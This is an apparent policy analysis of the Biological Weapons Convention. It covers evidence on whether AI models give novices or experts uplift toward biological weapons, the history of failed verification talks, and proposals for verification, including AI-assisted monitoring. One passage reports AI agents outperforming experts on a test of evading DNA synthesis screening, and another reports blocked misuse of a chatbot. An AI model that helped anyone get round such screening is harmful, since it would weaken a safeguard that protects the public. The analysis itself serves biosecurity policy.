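Screening has had gaps for years. In 2020 Warmbrod and colleagues wrote that the companies in the main industry consortium, which had agreed to screen, made up only about 80 per cent of providers. Free software makes screening cheaper for the other providers but doesn't oblige them to do it. Laws could make it compulsory, and Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to do so. At the August event, speakers linked such screening software to the national measures that Article IV requires.

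### Could AI lower the skill an attacker needs?

UNIDIR offers little direct evidence about AI and biological weapons. Warmbrod and colleagues described biology as getting cheaper and more accessible, and Khotcholava includes AI-enabled risks among the threats that Biological Weapons Convention measures must cover. But AI developers and biosecurity researchers are the ones who have measured those risks.

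*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes two early studies with reassuring results. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. In a RAND exercise, teams with and without chatbots produced attack plans of similar viability.

More recent models have done much better on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with large language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The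 models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people with more practice with them might have gained more.

It is harder to judge how much AI helps with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices to do practical biology. The chatbots did not produce the expected improvement. One explanation was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing experiments. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that another cause was the wrong advice the models had often given. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers.

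Better advice should help, but only repeating the trial with current models would show how much. The evidence that AI helps novices is therefore strong for planning and computer tasks but still unsettled for laboratory work.

### Could it extend what experts can do?

The BWC binds states, and many states already have trained scientists and well-equipped laboratories, so AI's help to experts may matter more for the treaty than its help to beginners. On help to experts, UNIDIR can cite the 2020 passage on protein engineering, the biodesign brief and RAND's index, but only the 2020 passage is its own analysis.

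According to the September review, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) outperformed the median expert on some tests of DNA design and laboratory automation, and on a test of evading synthesis screening. The screening result suggests that screening software will need regular updates to remain useful. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from planning to automated experiments.

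Other findings suggest limits. The UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude chatbot for worrying biological research, which the company blocked. The cases show that trained people turn to AI for risky work, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it would have helped them or whether they intended to make weapons.

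### Could it help defence and the treaty?

Warmbrod and colleagues wrote that large datasets and DNA sequencing could provide evidence to confirm or refute an alleged violation of the BWC, and that faster responses to disease could help a country that had been attacked. UNIDIR's August session included working examples, such as a WHO platform that governments can use to score gaps in their own controls. A German project used AI to look for unexpected changes in industrial production, which could be useful for verification.

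SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) covers the daily work of carrying out the treaty in more detail, including how AI could monitor activity in laboratories, classify goods for export control and assist with national reports. SIPRI argues that national oversight is becoming more administratively complex and that countries differ widely in their capacity to manage it. This is a good reason to try such tools, but the countries with the weakest oversight systems may also find the tools hardest to run.

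Some defensive measures would be difficult to agree on in Geneva. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 recommends protecting certain biological tools and datasets, even though they also contribute to medical advances. Governments that already complain about export controls could see this as another breach of Article X. The RAND report also treats preparing for outbreaks as a form of deterrence. Governments should find such preparation easier to accept because it restricts nobody's access to technology.

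### Why some scholars doubt the danger

Better tools do not by themselves give a government a reason to build biological weapons. In their October 2025 paper, *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus count only about two dozen state programmes since the start of the twentieth century, with a peak of ten in the late 1970s. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Cross and Carus argue that states have avoided biological weapons mainly because they have little military use, and that the number of programmes has not risen as biology has advanced.

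Cross and Carus cite a 2020 work by John Borrie and Revill that cautions against technological determinism, the idea that a technology drives its own adoption regardless of politics or institutions. It says that a weapons programme with military value still needs a sophisticated organisation, money, facilities and considerable experience. Revill, who heads UNIDIR's programme, has therefore made part of the sceptics' case himself. Neither Cross nor Carus was among the listed speakers at the briefs on biodesign tools and frontier AI.

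Production is another obstacle. Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge researcher who argues that AI may help with design, but people still have to test designs repeatedly in the real world.

Biosecurity researchers have replied mostly about skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, claim that the models of the time could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt this claim for novices using mid-2025 models. But it also makes part of the sceptics' argument out of date, since Cross and Carus had written that no public study was known to have tested AI advice in practice.

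The argument about motives is harder to answer, and the tests of AI models don't refute it. Its weak point is the historical record, because Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies have often misjudged these programmes and that the United States grossly underestimated the Soviet one. A low count of known programmes is therefore only partly reassuring. Terrorists also care less than generals about military usefulness. Cross and Carus reply that only apocalyptic groups would be likely to want a pandemic, and that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today.

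They consider assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock more likely than mass attacks. Khotcholava's emphasis on agriculture and military materiel fits that view better than a focus on pandemics alone would. The view also affects what the BWC should do about AI. Screening DNA orders and restricting dangerous models could make misuse harder for individuals, but a government with its own laboratories could get round many of these controls. Other states would still need some way to judge what those laboratories were doing.

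## Could compliance with the treaty be checked?

UNIDIR's James Revill acknowledges that no system governments would accept and pay for could guarantee finding a secret biological weapons programme. But he has argued in a series of papers since 2022 that several imperfect measures together could give States Parties much more confidence in one another. The Working Group has discussed verification since 2023 without agreeing on a system.

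### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can measure a country's uranium and compare the amount with its records. This method works badly for bacteria because they multiply. If a treaty limited how much of an agent a laboratory could hold, a stock below the limit could grow past it within hours. A list of dangerous agents would help inspectors decide where to look. But Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, warns that states would take a long time to agree on a list and that it would leave out new agents.

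There are also far too many laboratories to watch. About 17,000 institutions published research on biology in 2022. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023), a primer for diplomats, cites a count of 51 working laboratories at the highest level of containment, about half of them smaller than a tennis court. Much of their equipment and knowledge could be used to make weapons as well as vaccines. The Netherlands remarked in 1992 that nobody should expect a biological weapons centre to have a sign outside identifying it.

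Companies worry that inspectors will expose their secrets. Nikita Smidovich, who worked on the UN inspections in Iraq, said that chemical firms accepted inspections partly out of guilt over their industry's past role in weapons. He said that biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and never accepted intrusive visits.

The treaty's founders did not plan for international inspectors either. Feakes (2023), the head of the ISU, quotes an early treaty document in the briefing *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, according to which the convention would rest on "national rather than on international means of verification".

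### How the protocol talks failed

Iraq's biological weapons programme, which drew wide attention during the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded some governments that this was not enough. That year States Parties set up an expert group, VEREX. It assessed 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications to interviewing staff on site, and reported in 1993 that combinations of them could strengthen the treaty, although some of the technology was not yet good enough. Another body, the Ad Hoc Group, began work on a legally binding protocol in 1995.

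*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes what went wrong in the talks. Borrie and Lennane had taken part as diplomats for New Zealand and Australia. After 24 sessions, the draft still contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. In 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries wanted to go on negotiating from the old draft.

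The negotiators had planned for an organisation with about 250 staff that would cost $30 million a year and make around 100 visits and inspections annually. The United States rejected the compromise in July 2001, saying the protocol would not improve US ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The talks then collapsed.

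Many countries criticised the United States for this. But Revill, Borrie and Lennane point out that other major powers shared some of its concerns, and that most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with softer terms. So much of the text was in dispute that the protocol might well have failed even if the United States had not objected.

### The programme's case for a new approach

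The Non-Aligned Movement has consistently called for new negotiations on a binding protocol. Revill and colleagues doubt that it would be right to copy the earlier protocol that the Ad Hoc Group worked on. They argue that the group never agreed on a robust regime and that both science and politics have changed since. Gene editing could help someone make new weapons, but investigators can now use microbial forensics (working out where an organism came from) and far more public data. Rivalry between the great powers has made ambitious agreements harder to reach.

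They recommended repeating the VEREX exercise with current technology and building up the institutions around the treaty. They also wanted clear procedures for consulting a suspected state under Article V and for complaining to the Security Council under Article VI. Better Article VI procedures would help least in the most serious disputes, because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

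In the 2023 primer, Revill's working definition of verification is a process of collecting and analysing data that all States Parties must agree to and that must test compliance with explicit obligations in the treaty. He cautioned that evidence of a violation will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so governments will have to make a political judgement, drawing partly on their own intelligence. The primer deals only with developing, producing and stockpiling weapons, not using them.

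Revill lists warning signs, adapted from a 2013 British paper, rather than describing a typical modern weapons programme, because past programmes varied greatly in size, budget and purpose and a new one could look different again. A country that publishes its biodefence research and answers questions promptly gives less cause for concern than one that buys equipment secretly or runs closed laboratories whose scientists never publish. No single sign is likely to be conclusive.

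Any serious system for checking compliance would also cost far more than the treaty's present budget of about $2.1 million a year. The primer puts the OPCW's spending on verification and inspections at $32.4 million and the nuclear inspectorate's at $164.3 million.

### Inspections and the alternatives

Most past discussion assumed that the BWC would copy the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would declare relevant sites, inspectors would visit some of them routinely, and a challenge inspection could follow if one state suspected another. Russia and China have supported some form of routine industry inspections, while the United States has doubted their value. Revill suggested that interested countries hold trial inspections, as negotiators did for the chemical treaty. Britain and Brazil reported on a practice visit in 1996, during the protocol talks. New trials would be worthwhile because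 part of the dispute is about how much a visiting team can learn about a laboratory and how much the laboratory must reveal, which are factual questions.

Revill (2024), in *Possible Models of BWC Verification*, accepts that the chemical model could increase confidence but argues that other models might meet states' concerns better and cost less. The right model depends on what states want verification to do. They disagree about this too, according to The Trench's *Future BTWC verification system*. Some may see verification as a way to demonstrate their own compliance, and others as a way to deter or detect violations by other states.

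UNIDIR asked four experts whether compliance with the treaty could be checked. In *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024), they explain what they mean by verification, what it is for and what states should verify.

One major disagreement is over whether to treat all states equally. Anastasia Malygina of Saint Petersburg State University wants a legally binding system that gives every state the same duties. States would file declarations within a year, and inspections of certain facilities would follow. Analysts would use the results to map risks, and the declarations and inspections would expand after five years. Ajey Lele, of the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, also wants consistent rules.

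Jeremy Littlewood, a Canadian policy analyst, argues that verification need not be equal or reciprocal. Allegations of weapons work concern fewer than 10 per cent of States Parties, so uniform, highly intrusive inspections would mostly burden countries that nobody suspects. He would start with the least intrusive measures and use the most intrusive only in cases that warrant them. This would make better use of a small budget. But someone would have to decide which countries to examine more closely, and those countries would probably call the decision political.

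The experts also want to check different things. Lele wants to detect covert work, including by non-state groups, and would look at private laboratories and supply chains. Littlewood's first priority is to establish whether anyone has used a biological weapon, a task the primer left out. Matthew Shearer of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American of the four, believes there is too much biology in the world to assess it all. He favours a protocol, although his government rejected the last one. It would set concrete standards for laws, oversight, reporting and cooperation, then verify that states meet them.

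These approaches have different blind spots:

| Approach | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations with routine and challenge inspections | False or incomplete declarations; unexplained work at a declared site | Undeclared sites that nobody suspects; work that staff can hide or stop before a visit |
| Graduated checks, as Littlewood proposes | Use of a weapon; suspicious activity in countries under closer scrutiny | An early programme in a country with a good reputation |
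| Checks on how states carry out the treaty, as Shearer proposes | Missing laws, weak oversight, absent reports | A deliberate programme in a country with good laws and paperwork |
| Consultation and investigation on request, under Articles V and VI | A specific violation that another state has noticed | Anything that no state has noticed or dares to raise |

Shearer's approach is probably the easiest to carry out, because inspectors can check a law or a report more easily than an intention. It is also the weakest against a determined government. Littlewood's approach comes closer to addressing the problem that most worries states, but it depends heavily on good intelligence.

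### The tools that already exist

In *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (UNIDIR, 2019), Filippa Lentzos divides the existing tools into legally binding, politically binding and voluntary ones, and describes verification as an elusive fourth layer.

The best known are the yearly confidence-building measures. According to *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), they aim to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". SIPRI reports that 136 of 189 States Parties submitted at least one report between 2020 and mid-2025, but only 60 did so every year. Another 35 had never submitted one. SIPRI attributes the gaps more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance, so a missing report is weak evidence that a state is violating the treaty. No treaty body checks the reports, so even a complete one does not prove compliance.

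Peer review exercises give foreign experts a closer look at how a country carries out the treaty. Revill's earlier study, *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, explored the idea as a response to the lack of agreement after 2001. UNIDIR's summary of Espona's report on the six exercises since 2013 presents such transparency measures as no substitute for verification. Countries volunteer to host and can decide what visitors see, so peer review is better at spreading good practice than at finding violations. The six exercises also cover only a small part of the treaty's membership.

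UNIDIR's database of national measures is meant to help governments carry out the treaty, but it could also support a system like Littlewood's or Shearer's, since both use national measures as evidence of compliance. However, some laws in the database may not be enforced.

The World Health Organization's Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool is another form of self-assessment. It takes a government or an institution through a series of steps, calculates a risk score and identifies priorities for action. It could help a country find weaknesses it did not know about. But the people being assessed supply the answers, so other states would have to take the score largely on trust.

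### Working backwards from a hypothetical weapon

At UNIDIR's August 2026 session on practical tools, VERTIC and King's College London presented a way to study which of these measures would detect a real programme. They borrowed acquisition path analysis from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses it to plan nuclear inspections.

The researchers start with a hypothetical weapons programme and map the routes it could take, from obtaining an agent to turning it into a weapon. For each step, they identify "observables", signs that an outsider might detect. They assess how well different verification measures would pick these up.

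Suppose a government secretly used part of a declared vaccine plant for weapons work. Its yearly report would show that the plant existed, but might not show the change of use. Purchase records might show something odd, and Malygina suggests looking at the amount and type of protective equipment a site buys, since dangerous agents still require special precautions. An inspection could reveal more, but would cost more and put the company's secrets at greater risk. If the work took place at an undeclared site, a measure limited to declared plants would miss it.

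According to UNIDIR, the researchers tested the method against the existing confidence-building measures and found important gaps, because the measures did not always capture the relevant signs. This is a stronger criticism than the low number of reports, because some gaps would remain even if every country reported on time.

The method also makes arguments about verification more concrete, because diplomats can compare how much confidence a measure adds at a particular step with its cost and intrusiveness. But the results depend on the scenarios, and analysts can only look for signs they have thought of. Nuclear programmes need uranium or plutonium, which limits the possible routes to a weapon. There are many more routes to a biological weapon, so a set of scenarios is less likely to include the one a government chooses.

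### Could AI do the checking?

In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would help uphold the BWC with an AI verification system that all countries could trust. American diplomats later invited other countries to join. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) welcomed the announcement and pointed to its own work using machine learning against nuclear proliferation.

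The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes pathogen lists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate for the range of possible threats. SIPRI wrote in its March 2026 analysis that AI could in theory search scientific papers, satellite images and national reports for patterns that deserve a closer look.

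False alarms would be a serious problem. If software scanned 17,000 institutions, one of which was hiding a weapons programme, and it never missed a programme but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent institutions, it would produce about 170 false alarms and one correct alarm. Real performance could be much worse, because SIPRI considers many of the data sources incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful research often looks the same as prohibited work.

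In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) argue that AI should assist human analysts and never replace their judgement on serious accusations. They call for purpose-built systems that others can audit. Human review would catch many false alarms, but it takes staff, and the BWC has almost none. If the reviewers worked for one government, other governments might dismiss their conclusions.

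Data is also hard to obtain, because the most useful information may be held by companies and military laboratories that have reasons to withhold it. The VERIBIO project, run by two universities in Hamburg, is trying to detect misuse of an industrial process without exposing its confidential details. Its researchers use AI to learn the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in the process and identify departures from it. A change might mean that someone has replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent.

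VERIBIO is at an early stage. Even if it works, a company would have to allow the monitoring, and inspectors would need to find out whether an alarm had an innocent cause. It could not monitor a hidden plant. But it addresses one of the objections that contributed to the protocol's failure, and a system for a few agreed plants seems more achievable than software that monitors all of biology.

Trust may be the hardest problem, because the BWC has no agreed way to examine or challenge a conclusion reached with AI. SIPRI warns that without shared standards, AI could deepen disagreements. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* is more hopeful, arguing that AI could help states collect and compare information within the existing treaty, though it cannot create a regime they have not agreed to.

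Governments could start by using AI on their yearly reports. SIPRI suggests using language models to pull information from scanned forms and flag contradictions before a government submits its report. Officials would still have to check the results and take responsibility for them. This could make reporting easier for honest governments with few staff, but it would not catch a government that lies consistently.

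### Where the Working Group stands

The Working Group first debated compliance and verification over three days in December 2023, when many countries were still at an early stage in their thinking. The group had set aside seven days for the subject up to the end of 2025. Revill thought this was too little time to design a system, but perhaps enough for a "roadmap".

The October 2025 draft report would give technical questions to a new group on verification. This resembles the repeat of VEREX that Revill, Borrie and Lennane proposed in 2022, but negotiators could have had the idea without UNIDIR because the original VEREX was an obvious precedent. States Parties have not adopted the draft. As the negotiators' last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels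 Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

UNIDIR had planned to develop a verification mechanism in 2026. Its list of publications up to May includes no design for one, and in September it still referred to the "continued absence of a formal verification regime". The August session on practical tools was useful preparation but far from a mechanism.

There is little evidence that governments cite the programme's verification reports, but the programme has at least brought them to negotiators' attention. At UNIDIR's *Options for BWC verification* (2024), an event during the Working Group's fifth session, Revill and Shearer spoke alongside a Mexican diplomat serving as a Friend of the Chair. Researchers also use UNIDIR's work. SIPRI's analysis, for example, cites Lentzos's paper and a 2025 article by Revill on what AI can and cannot do for verification.
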